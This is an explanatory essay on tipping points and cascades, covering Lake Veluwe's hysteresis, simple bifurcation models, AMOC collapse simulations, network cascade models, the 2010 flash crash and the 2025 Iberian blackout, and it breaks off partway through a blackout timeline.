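# Tipping points and irreversible cascades in catastrophic risk: whether they exist and whether they can be detected early

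## What is a tipping point, and what is the alternative?

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state. Ecologists use the term for lakes and forests, climate scientists for ice sheets and ocean currents. People who study catastrophic risk have borrowed it to ask whether a civilisation, or its control over artificial intelligence, could fail in the same way. The alternative is harm that accumulates gradually, where each small increase in the cause adds a little more damage.

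Two imaginary lakes show the difference. Both are shallow, lie among farms, and receive the same amount of fertiliser, which rises a little every year. The first lake gets slightly murkier with each increase and clears again if the farmers spread less. The second stays clear for years, then turns green within a single season, and it stays green even when the farmers go back to the amount they used the year before.

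The fertiliser is the driver, the slowly changing outside condition that pushes the system (mathematicians call it the control parameter). The steadily clouding lake is a case of gradual degradation, in which harm grows roughly in step with the driver and the system keeps responding in the same way. Dakos (2024) gives a similar example in which fish numbers fall in proportion as pollution rises, without collapsing. The lake that turned green had a threshold, a value of the driver, or a rate of change in it, beyond which the system responds differently.

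Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands shows what happens at such a threshold. *What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) describes how underwater plants kept the lake clear, which let light reach the plants. Nutrients from outside slowly made the water murkier, until the plants began to run short of light. As plants died back, the water became murkier still, which reduced the plants further. This is an amplifying feedback, a process in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Textbooks call it "positive feedback", even when the result is harmful. The same loop can make the water clearer once enough plants have come back.

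Before it switches, a lake like this may lose resilience, the ability to return to its former state after a disturbance. This loss isn't visible from the shore, but it slows the lake's recovery. Early on, a storm stirs up the mud and the water clears in a week. Later, the same storm might leave it cloudy for a month, and eventually for good.

The failure of one part of a system can also cause other parts to fail, a sequence called a cascade. Swans and coots fed on the plants of Lake Veluwe, and their numbers were low for as long as the plants were gone. Cascades and tipping points often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the birds declined in exact proportion to the plants, with no threshold in their response, it would still be a cascade.

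The phrase "tipping point" is older than the science. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* traces the literal sense, the point at which a thing starts to fall over, to an 1894 newspaper. The figurative sense became popular in the late 1950s as a name for the share of Black residents at which white families began to leave an American neighbourhood. Morton Grodzins reported in Scientific American in October 1957 that estate agents already talked of "tipping a building", and that a neighbourhood which had begun to change rarely changed back. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled the process in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) then spread the phrase to fashions and crime rates. In December 2005 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen warned the American Geophysical Union of climate tipping points "beyond which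 there is no redemption". Russill and Nyssa (2009) found in *The tipping point trend in climate change communication* that newspapers took up climate tipping points before scientific journals did. They could find only three research papers on the subject from before 2007, all of them about melting Arctic sea ice.

### Abrupt, self-amplifying, irreversible

The phrase picked up three different meanings. Gladwell's examples were sudden and self-reinforcing, and Hansen's warning added irreversibility. Someone who hears "tipping point" today will probably assume all three, and formal definitions do little to separate them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a tipping point as a critical threshold "beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so the change need not be either. *Tipping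 Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a formal definition that Timothy Lenton and colleagues proposed in 2008. That definition requires only that a tiny push past a critical value of the driver make a large difference within some chosen period, with no requirement for feedback or permanence. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) treats abruptness and irreversibility as additional features that many definitions include.

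Van Nes and colleagues would use "tipping point" for any case where an amplifying feedback drives accelerating change into a new state. This is the most useful definition because it gives researchers a specific mechanism to look for and lets them ask separately how fast the change happens and whether it can be undone.

Schelling's model is a clear example of self-amplification. In it, 100 white and 50 Black people might live in one neighbourhood, and each will stay only while the other group's share remains below a personal limit. Half of each group would accept equal numbers, the most tolerant would accept being outnumbered two to one, and the least tolerant would accept nobody from the other group. A mixture of 25 and 25 can satisfy everyone in it, but it does not last because it also attracts newcomers, and sooner or later more of them come from one group. A few people in the other group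 are then too heavily outnumbered and move out. This leaves the rest of their group even more outnumbered, so a few more go, and this continues until only one group remains, even if nobody wanted that outcome.

The feedback does not always lead to tipping, though. When Schelling made the two groups equal in size and raised the limits, so that the median resident would accept being outnumbered two and a half to one, a mixture of 80 residents from each group stayed stable under fairly large disturbances. He also remarked that few if any of his diagrams showed clearly which point to call the "tipping point", since cumulative processes began at several places. The evidence from real cities is mixed. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, an analysis of US census data from 1970 to 2000, found tipping-like departures of white residents in most cities, at minority shares of between 5 and 20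 per cent. Other researchers dispute the tipping account of residential segregation, even though the idea got its name there.

The clearest examples of change with some of the three properties but not others come from the climate. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) discusses two of them. One is ice-sheet loss, which amplifies itself because the surface sinks into lower, warmer air as it melts, and then melts faster. It is also irreversible on any timescale that matters to people now alive, but it is not abrupt. Several metres of sea-level rise may take many centuries, and Kopp and colleagues point out that this is far less dramatic than the same rise over one or two centuries, because people can adapt.

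Arctic summer sea ice is nearly the opposite case. Lindsay and Zhang published the first research paper on climate tipping points in 2005, and its title asked whether the thinning ice had already passed one. Most researchers no longer consider the ice a tipping point, because its summer area shrinks roughly in line with warming and could recover if the warming were reversed. Open water absorbs sunlight that ice would have reflected, which amplifies the loss of ice, but other processes evidently hold this feedback in check. An amplifying feedback therefore produces a tipping point only if it is strong enough to overcome the processes that oppose it.

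A change can also be abrupt without any feedback. If a tanker spills its load into a river and the fish die overnight, the change is sudden only because its cause was sudden. A graph of fish numbers would show a sharp drop that someone might well call a tipping point, even though no feedback in the river drove it.

### What "irreversible" can mean

"Irreversible" is the word that does most of the work in arguments about catastrophe, and it has at least three meanings:

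- No return at any value of the driver. A species that has died out stays extinct, however clean the water later becomes.
- Return only after a large reversal. The change can be undone, but only by pushing the driver back well past the point where the change happened. This property is called hysteresis.
- Return too slow to help those affected. An ice sheet could regrow in a cold enough climate, but snowfall would need thousands of years to rebuild it, which is no use to a coastal city.

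Lake Veluwe is a well-documented case of hysteresis. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) analysed some three decades of measurements from the lake in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. The lake lost its clear, plant-dominated state in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained it only when phosphorus was below 0.10. In 1979 the water authorities cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre to about 1. Chlorophyll, the usual measure of algae, promptly fell from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to around 50. But the water stayed murky because there were no plants to hold the sediment down, and wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring it up. Clear water covered the whole lake again only from 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the bream from about 120 to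 40 kilograms per hectare.

The lake recovered seventeen years after the cut, so people who swam in it as children in the 1960s could reasonably have called the change irreversible in the sense of "too slow" as well. This evidence comes from one lake, and Ibelings and colleagues reconstructed part of the early record from counts of the birds that ate the plants and mussels. They also say that field data alone could not prove cause and effect. The water turned murky more slowly than in the story of the imaginary lake. The plants were already thinning in the late 1960s, and the last ones disappeared in the early 1970s.

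An existential catastrophe is irreversible in the sense that there is no return at all, because the term covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A collapse from which people rebuild after a thousand years does not qualify, although it would be irreversible for everyone who lived through it and for thirty or so generations after them. Hysteresis is harder to classify. A way back might exist but require a large, organised effort, when the collapse has destroyed every institution that could organise one. If nobody ever regains that ability, the loss is permanent even though a return was possible in principle. Calling a change "irreversible" therefore tells us little about existential risk unless we also specify the sense and the period.

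An existential catastrophe does not have to be abrupt or self-amplifying either. Fish numbers that fall in strict proportion to pollution will still reach zero if pollution keeps rising, and if those were the last fish of their species, cleaning the river afterwards will not bring them back. Gradual degradation gives people more chances to stop the damage, but does not guarantee that they will.

### Two questions, and why the answers matter

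Do the systems whose failure would be catastrophic have tipping points, and can anyone detect them in time? Most of the tests come from ecology and climate science. Researchers can compare hundreds of lakes but have only one global civilisation to study, so applying a result from lakes to societies, or to AI, requires an argument each time.

Whether tipping points exist matters to lake managers. If a murky lake has a second, clear state available at the same nutrient level, a single large intervention may be enough. Managers could remove the fish that stir up the mud, or add predators that eat the smaller fish, and the returning plants would keep the water clear. If each nutrient level allows only one state, the effect of the intervention wears off. *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) reports on an analysis by Thomas Davidson and colleagues that found no sign of two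 alternative states in temperate lakes. Graeber, a researcher quoted in the article, concludes that adding predatory fish cannot stabilise a shallow lake in the long term, and that only continued nutrient reduction works. Evidence from Lake Veluwe alone cannot settle the question, because the lake had a large fall in phosphorus as well as the bream catch.

The same distinction applies to larger dangers. Under gradual degradation, each unit of restraint adds roughly the same amount of safety, and people can proceed by trial and error as long as the damage is reversible. Near a tipping point, the last small step may do more damage than all the earlier ones combined. It is then sensible to keep a margin below the threshold, because once it is crossed, effort may achieve nothing until the driver has been reduced a long way. People who mistake a tipping point for gradual degradation may cross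 it without realizing. If they imagine a threshold where none exists, they may relax while they are below it or give up once they think they have crossed it, which is one of Kopp and colleagues' worries about the term.

Whether a tipping point can be detected early depends partly on how the system tips. Van Nes and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A slowly changing driver can wear down the system's resilience, which may leave traces in the data beforehand. A single large shock, such as a fire or a severe winter, can also push the system into another state without any earlier loss of stability, so there is no such trace to find.

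Even a correct warning is useful only if it leaves enough lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the last moment when action can still prevent the change. That moment may come after the threshold has been crossed. Hastings and colleagues note that ecosystems can change slowly once past a threshold, so quick action may still rescue a coral reef that has, in effect, already tipped. Where warnings are reliable and lead times are long, it makes sense to spend money on monitoring and hold the most expensive measures in reserve. Where warnings are unreliable or lead times are short, people have to build protection before they know whether they need it, and keep paying for it in the years when nothing happens.

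## How can a small change produce a large and lasting one?

Lake Veluwe turned murky at one phosphorus level and cleared only at a much lower one. A short equation, the standard model of a tipping point, behaves in the same way:

dx/dt = m + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, m is the driver, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. For a lake, x might be the clarity of the water and m how well conditions suit the plants, so more fertiliser means a lower m. The numbers have no units, and no real lake follows the equation exactly. Mathematicians use it because many complicated systems behave like it close to a threshold.

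The term x represents the amplifying feedback, in which clearer water helps the plants and the plants make the water clearer. The term −x³ opposes this feedback, weakly when x is small but strongly enough when x is large to stop x from growing forever.

The system is at rest wherever the right-hand side equals zero. With m = 0 this happens at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1. A nudge from x = 1 down to 0.9 makes the right-hand side 0.9 − 0.729, which is positive, so x climbs back. A nudge up to 1.1 makes it negative, so x falls back. The state x = 1 is therefore stable, and so is x = −1. The state x = 0 is unstable, because a nudge to 0.1 makes the right-hand side positive, so x rises to 1, and a nudge to −0.1 sends it to −1.

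This is often pictured as a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. The valley floors are the two stable states, and the hilltop is the unstable one. Friction is strong enough that the ball stops at the bottom of a valley instead of swinging past. Changing the driver, m, reshapes the landscape. As m falls, the upper valley becomes shallower, and its floor and the hilltop move towards each other. They meet at x ≈ 0.577, when m reaches −2√3/9, or about −0.385. Below that value the upper valley no longer exists, and the ball rolls into the lower one. Fang and colleagues derive this threshold and its mirror image at +0.385.

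This is what happens to a system that starts in the upper state while the driver slowly falls and then slowly rises again:

| Driver m | Resting state x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 |
| back to −0.20 | −1.09 |
| back to 0 | −1.00 |
| up to +0.38 | −0.63 |
| up to +0.39 | 1.16 |

Lowering the driver from 0 to −0.38 moves the state by 0.37. Lowering it by another 0.01 moves the state by 1.79, nearly five times as far, because that step removes the valley that was holding the ball.

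The change lasts because of hysteresis. Once the ball is in the lower valley, raising m back to −0.38 restores the upper valley but does not lift the ball into it. The ball returns only when m passes +0.385 and the lower valley disappears. Between the two thresholds, both states are possible, and which one the system is in depends on its history. If m can never get as high as +0.385, perhaps because a lake's mud keeps releasing old phosphorus, changing the driver alone cannot return the system to its earlier state.

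Mathematicians call the appearance or disappearance of a stable state a bifurcation, so this route is known as bifurcation-induced tipping. Tipping this way can be slow. At m = 0, a small disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in half a time unit, but at m = −0.39, just past the threshold, the state takes roughly 30 time units to drift through the place where the valley used to be. If the driver turns back soon enough, the upper valley can reappear with the ball still inside it, so quick action may rescue a coral reef that has passed its threshold.

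### Why amplification is not enough

Two stable states need an unstable one between them, where small departures grow. Growing departures are what an amplifying feedback produces, so there is no tipping without one. But the feedback also has to beat whatever opposes it, which it apparently fails to do in Arctic summer sea ice. An adjustable middle term in the equation shows the difference:

dx/dt = m + bx − x³

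The number b is the strength of the amplification minus the strength of any damping that acts in proportion to x. Fang and colleagues give b > 0 as the condition for two stable states. Suppose the amplification has strength 1, as before, but the damping has strength 1.5. Then b is −0.5, and there is exactly one resting state for every value of m. Near x = 0, the amplification still makes the system respond three times as strongly to the driver as it would without it, but there is no jump or hysteresis.

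Differences between places can also make a region change gradually even when each part of it changes abruptly. A region might contain a hundred separate patches of vegetation whose tipping points, because their soils differ, are spread evenly between m = −0.2 and m = −0.6. As m falls, one patch would tip for every 0.004 of change, and the region's total plant cover would decline almost smoothly. Each patch would still have hysteresis, though, so raising m by 0.004 would not restore the patch that tipped most recently. A smooth regional decline is therefore poor evidence that people could easily reverse the loss.

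In other cases the local jumps may disappear too. Hastings and colleagues cite theoretical and some field evidence that spatial systems tend to withstand more change than models without space suggest. Vegetation under stress can rearrange itself into patterns, which sometimes makes its response to the driver gradual. They add that researchers worked out most known tipping mechanisms in models without space, and call tipping in spatial systems perhaps one of the biggest open challenges.

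### Pushed over by chance

A ball can also leave a valley that still exists. Weather, disease and ordinary accidents constantly disturb real systems. In noise-induced tipping, these random disturbances carry a system over the hilltop while its old state is still stable, even if the driver doesn't change.

How likely this is depends mostly on the height of the climb out of the valley. In the standard model, the climb is 0.25 at m = 0 but only 0.025 at m = −0.3, a little over three-quarters of the way to the threshold. For weak noise, the logarithm of the average wait before the system escapes is roughly proportional to the height of the climb divided by the variance of the noise. If the average wait is some multiple of e¹⁰, halving the climb cuts it to roughly the same multiple of e⁵, or about 150 times shorter.

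Several disturbances close together can tip a system that would recover from any one of them alone. At m = 0, a push of 0.6 takes x from 1 to 0.4, and it recovers. If a second push of 0.6 comes before x starts to recover, it takes x to −0.2, on the far side of the hill. Random disturbances can also push the system back, since the old valley is still there, but the wait may be very long if the new valley is deeper.

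The best-known example in climate models is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north in the Atlantic. The AMOC has its own amplifying feedback. The water it brings north is salty and therefore dense, so it sinks and keeps the circulation going. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, less water sinks, and the circulation weakens further.

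*AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* (Romanou, Rind and colleagues, 2022) describes ten simulations with a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS), all with the same mid-range emissions and differing only in their starting conditions. After 400 years the AMOC was strong in eight runs and had collapsed in two. Nobody had added fresh water to the model ocean, which is the usual way to force a collapse. The runs diverged because of chance differences in how sea ice moved and melted in the Irminger Sea, off south-east Greenland. *Atmospheric Response to a Collapse of the North Atlantic Circulation* (Orbe, Rind and colleagues) explains that the melting reduced evaporation, which left the surface water less salty. The runs diverged after 2090, when carbon dioxide (CO₂) was rising only slowly, from 597 parts per million (ppm) to 643 ppm in 2200. By 2400, the global average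 winter temperature was about 1°C lower in the collapsed runs than in the others.

There is an explanation for this other than pure noise-induced tipping. Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, found the same kind of split in a simpler climate model. The AMOC survived in every run under low emissions, collapsed in every run under high emissions, and collapsed in only some runs under mid-range emissions. They then held CO₂ at 460 ppm and started eleven runs from almost identical conditions. Some collapsed after 400 to 500 years and others took more than 6,000. Two had not collapsed when the runs ended after 7,000 years.

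Börner and colleagues think the strong AMOC had already lost its stability somewhere between 360 and 460 ppm. On this reading, the circulation wandered chaotically around the place where the stable state had been, much as the standard model lingers just past −0.385. If so, collapse was already certain and only its timing depended on chance. When they plotted the GISS runs by the saltiness of the Atlantic, the runs split in a similar region. This supports their reading but doesn't prove it, because nobody has mapped the stable states of the GISS model. They also point out that a GISS run whose circulation was still weak in 2500 eventually recovered, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the collapse is permanent.

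*Quantifying risk of a noise-induced AMOC collapse* (Chapman, Ashwin and colleagues, 2024) examined whether natural variability could cause the AMOC to collapse today. The study measured natural swings in temperature and salt in four large climate models under pre-industrial conditions and fed them into a much simpler model. A collapse from this noise alone was unlikely, but it became more likely as warming pushed the system towards its threshold. In one case, where the driver temporarily exceeded the threshold, noise made a collapse less likely. The same emissions can therefore lead to different outcomes, which a single "safe" concentration would hide, so *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) argues for stating tipping risk as a probability for a given emissions path.

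### Too fast to follow

In rate-induced tipping, the driver changes faster than the system can follow. Tipping of this kind depends on how fast the driver changes rather than on whether it reaches a particular level, just as a waiter can carry a full bowl of soup to any table by walking slowly but will spill it by running.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, give an example simple enough to work out by hand. A valley and the hill next to it slide sideways together at a steady speed r, without changing shape. The ball lags behind the valley floor and so sits closer to the hilltop. If y is the ball's position measured from the midpoint between the two, then

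dy/dt = y² − μ + r

where μ is a fixed positive number that sets the shape of the landscape. With r = 0 the valley floor is at −√μ and the hilltop at +√μ. The slope pulls the ball back most strongly at the midpoint, where the pull equals μ. If r is below μ, the ball can settle at a steady distance behind the valley floor and travel along with it. If r is above μ, the pull is too weak everywhere between the valley floor and the hilltop, and the ball goes over. The valley is exactly as deep as it was at the start.

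*Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) distinguishes this kind of tipping from bifurcation-induced tipping, in which the system tips once the driver crosses a critical level, however slowly. Rate-induced tipping has no critical level and depends on the driver changing faster than a critical rate. For a system to tip through speed alone, the hilltop has to move past the place where the ball used to rest. In the standard model, lowering m from 0 to −0.3 never tips the system, however quickly it happens, because the old resting place at x = 1 is still on the safe side of the new hilltop at 0.34.

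Ashwin and colleagues also produced all three routes in a very simple climate model, which has a single temperature for the whole planet and ice that reflects more sunlight as the planet cools. Slowly dimming the sun removed the warm state. With a steady sun, random noise pushed the planet out of the warm state. In the third experiment, they changed how strongly reflection depends on temperature, but in a way that never removed the warm state. The temperature recovered when the rate parameter for this change was 0.18 per year, but not when it was 0.19.

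A much more detailed model now provides an example for the AMOC. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026), van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra raised the model's CO₂ from the pre-industrial level of 285 ppm to about four times that level, at three different constant rates. At 0.5 ppm a year, which took 1,750 years, the circulation stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 ppm a year it began to collapse at 2.02°C of warming, and at 5 ppm a year at 1.99°C. In the real atmosphere, CO₂ rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025.

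The slow run passed 2°C without a collapse, so the level of warming alone can't explain the collapses. Van Westen and colleagues' explanation is that warming also stabilises the AMOC, but slowly. It increases evaporation from the Atlantic and shrinks the sea ice, so less meltwater reaches the places where water sinks. Both effects leave the Atlantic saltier. If warming takes centuries, the deep water also warms and becomes lighter in step with the surface, so surface water can still sink. Under fast warming, the surface becomes lighter much sooner than the water below. Sinking stops, fresh water builds up in the upper ocean, and the salt feedback takes over. A far simpler ocean model had already produced this dependence on speed in 1997.

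These runs support only limited conclusions about the real ocean. All three add a constant 0.45 million cubic metres per second of fresh water to the North Atlantic, not far below the roughly 0.5 million at which this model's AMOC collapses even without warming. Van Westen and colleagues defend the added water as a correction because they think the real AMOC is closer to its threshold than the uncorrected model's. But under one mid-range emissions path, the AMOC collapsed with this correction and recovered with a smaller one of 0.18 million. The researchers also avoid calling the collapses "tipping points" because they don't know whether the circulation would stay collapsed if the climate held steady after 2500.

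Tests at three speeds can only place the critical rate somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year. Van Westen and colleagues suggest a critical warming rate of 0.29°C per decade, close to the rates that climate models project, but they calculated it without testing rates on either side. They assumed that the collapse would begin at 2.5°C in 2060, subtracted today's warming of about 1.5°C, and divided the remaining degree by the time between now and then.

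They used a simple model of the Atlantic, made of five boxes of water, to show how the speed of warming could matter. When warming had no effect on the supply of fresh water, 5°C of warming in the air over the northern Atlantic always made the circulation collapse, which is ordinary bifurcation-induced tipping. When warmer water reduced the supply, the circulation survived warming of 0.01°C a year but collapsed at 0.05°C a year. The fast run crossed a threshold that depends on warmth and fresh water together. The slow run avoided it because the ocean had time to warm, which reduced the supply of fresh water. There may therefore be no fixed danger level for warming alone, even though there is a boundary for the two drivers combined.

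### Which routes give a warning

Before a bifurcation the valley flattens, so the ball rolls back more slowly. In the standard model, the system recovers from a small disturbance at a rate of 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at m = 0 to 0.19 at m = −0.38 and reaches zero at the threshold. A disturbance that fades in a week at m = 0 takes more than ten weeks to fade at m = −0.38. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down, and most statistical early warning signals are attempts to measure it. It appears reliably only if the driver changes slowly enough for the system to stay close to its resting state.

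Noise-induced tipping needs no such flattening, so Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect methods built on slowing to predict it. If the driver is also drifting towards a threshold, slower recovery does show that smaller shocks are becoming dangerous, but not when one will arrive. The danger also grows faster than recovery slows. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) shows that near a threshold of this kind, the recovery rate shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance, while the height the system must climb to escape shrinks with that distance raised to the power 3/2. When a quarter of the distance is left, recovery is half as fast and the climb is an eighth as high. A noisy system may well tip before anyone notices much slowing.

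Whether rate-induced tipping can be detected early depends on how the driver speeds up. In the sliding valley, the ball recovers more slowly as r approaches μ. If the driver accelerates gently, this slowing could serve as a warning, and Ashwin and colleagues expect such cases to be predictable. If the driver moves too fast from the start, there is no period of slowing to observe. Börner and colleagues add that when identical emissions lead to different outcomes, indicators of slowing cannot distinguish the runs that will collapse from those that won't.

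For the AMOC, the formation of dense, sinking water at the surface may be a better thing to watch than the speed of recovery. In the fast runs of van Westen and colleagues, it had almost stopped about a century before the circulation fell below 5 million cubic metres per second, from a starting strength of about 13 million. But the collapse was already under way when this formation nearly stopped, and none of their runs lowered CO₂ at that point to test whether the collapse could still be stopped.

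## How does one failure spread into a cascade?

The feedbacks in Lake Veluwe and the AMOC work inside a single system. In a cascade, damage passes between separate parts, such as banks, power stations or people in a crowd, and the simplest way to describe it is to count failures. Suppose each failure causes k further failures on average. The first failure leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

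1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. That makes 2 failures when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 or above, the average has no limit, and a real chain may continue until it runs out of parts that can fail. Epidemiologists know this spreading ratio as the reproduction number of a disease.

The ratio may rise smoothly. In a hypothetical banking system, k starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.02 a year because banks hold a little less in reserve each year. The expected number of failures after one bank fails would be 10 in the first year, then 12.5, 17, 25 and 50. In the sixth year, k reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite number.

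Even when k is above 1, most failures may not grow into large cascades. If k is 1.1 and the number of further failures varies at random around that average (following a Poisson distribution), about 82 per cent of chains die out by themselves. A system past its threshold could survive three or four failures in a row, so a record of surviving failures is weak evidence that k is below 1.

### Nearly identical systems, opposite outcomes

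A single average also leaves out who can set off whom. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and each has a different threshold, one for each number from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

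If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably report a violent mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

This crowd is fragile because each person depends on exactly one other to join. Granovetter found a similar jump in a less contrived crowd, where thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About four people riot when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does when it is 12.5. Predicting the outcome would therefore require knowing the spread of thresholds very precisely, and few people could state their own threshold to within one rioter.

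In Granovetter's crowd, everybody can see everybody else. Duncan Watts, in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), gave each member of a network only a few randomly chosen neighbours. A member fails once a fixed share of its neighbours have failed. If that share is 18 per cent, one failed neighbour can bring down only members with five or fewer neighbours. A single failure can start a large cascade only if enough of these members are connected to each other.

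Adding links gives a failure more paths to spread along, but it also makes each neighbour a smaller share of a member's links, so a single failure is less likely to topple that member. In Watts's formula, the spreading ratio among easily toppled members is just under 1 when members average one link, 1.9 at three links, 1.3 at five and 0.9 at six. Large cascades are possible only where the ratio exceeds 1, between about one and six links.

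The upper end of this range is more worrying because cascades there, though very rare, take down almost the whole network. Most members can withstand the loss of one neighbour, so nearly all failures stay small. But if a failure hits the connected group of easily toppled members, they all fail, and the sturdier members around them then lose two or three neighbours at once, which can topple them too.

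*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) studies two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers and computers that need electricity. Each member of one network depends on a partner in the other. It fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. Each round of failures in one network can then cause another round in the other.

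A single random network with four links per member keeps a large connected part until it has lost about 75 per cent of its members. A linked pair of such networks loses its large connected part once about 39 per cent of one network's members have gone. The single network's connected part shrinks gradually to nothing, while the pair's drops from about 31 per cent of the members straight to zero.

Real infrastructure may not behave this way. In the model, a station that loses its computer stops at once, but a real one can often carry on, and communications also help operators contain a failure. Korkali and colleagues modelled some of these effects in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017) and found that closer links between power and communications made the system safer in all but the most extreme case. Whether a link is dangerous seems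 to depend on what the second network does during a failure, which a map of the connections doesn't show.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that dense links between banks make the financial system more stable against small shocks and less stable against large ones. In a simplified example, 20 banks each have 1 unit of capital, and one fails while owing equal amounts to the other 19. If the failure leaves those creditors 5 units short in total, each loses about 0.26 and survives. If the shortfall is 40, each loses about 2.1, more than its capital, and all of them fail.

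Suppose instead that the banks form five separate groups of four. The same failure now brings down the other three banks in the group, whether the shortfall is 5 or 40, and the remaining sixteen are unaffected. The densely linked system looks better in every small crisis, and most of the crises its managers see will be small.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, which traders now call the "flash crash". The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. The most important market that day was for E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 pm, outstanding buy orders for E-Minis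 had fallen by 55 per cent since the morning, to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch. They soon resold contracts, often to each other, which raised the volume and so made the fund's program sell faster.

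The price fell by about 3 per cent in the four minutes after 2:41. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings. By then, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the market for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but not trade, according to IFM (2011), a training institute for the futures industry. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program had sold fewer than half of its contracts by this point and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash without the feedback loop that sped it up. US authorities later also partly blamed a London trader who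 had placed large fake sell orders.

A second cascade was starting in individual shares as the first one ended. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused trading automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm but removed a buyer from the market. For some sell orders, the only bids left were placeholders, and some shares sold for as little as one cent. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

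A pause that applied to everyone helped to stop one cascade, while separate pauses by individual firms fed another. Regulators adopted the first kind of pause. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, described new rules that halt trading in a share if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, along with a ban on placeholder quotes. But at a hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets* (2011), Senator Carl Levin said that shares in at least 15 more companies had crashed since the new halts began. None of these crashes had spread across the whole market.

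### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of many causes and calls it the first of its kind because excessive voltage caused the cascade.

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, identify a feedback between rising voltage and disconnecting power stations as what drove the cascade. Voltage rises when too little equipment absorbs reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the lines and the machines without doing useful work. Power stations can absorb it, and so can special coils (shunt reactors), which Spanish operators connect by hand. If the voltage at a power station gets too high, a relay disconnects the station to protect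 it. If that station was absorbing reactive power, its loss raises the voltage at neighbouring stations, which may then disconnect too.

Half an hour earlier, the operators had been dealing with power swinging back and forth across the European grid, from 12:03 to 12:07 and again from 12:19 to 12:21. They reduced exports to France and connected 11 more lines. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the extra lines helped calm the swings but made the high voltage worse. The operators had also disconnected some reactors while voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

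ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and the earlier *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) give the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
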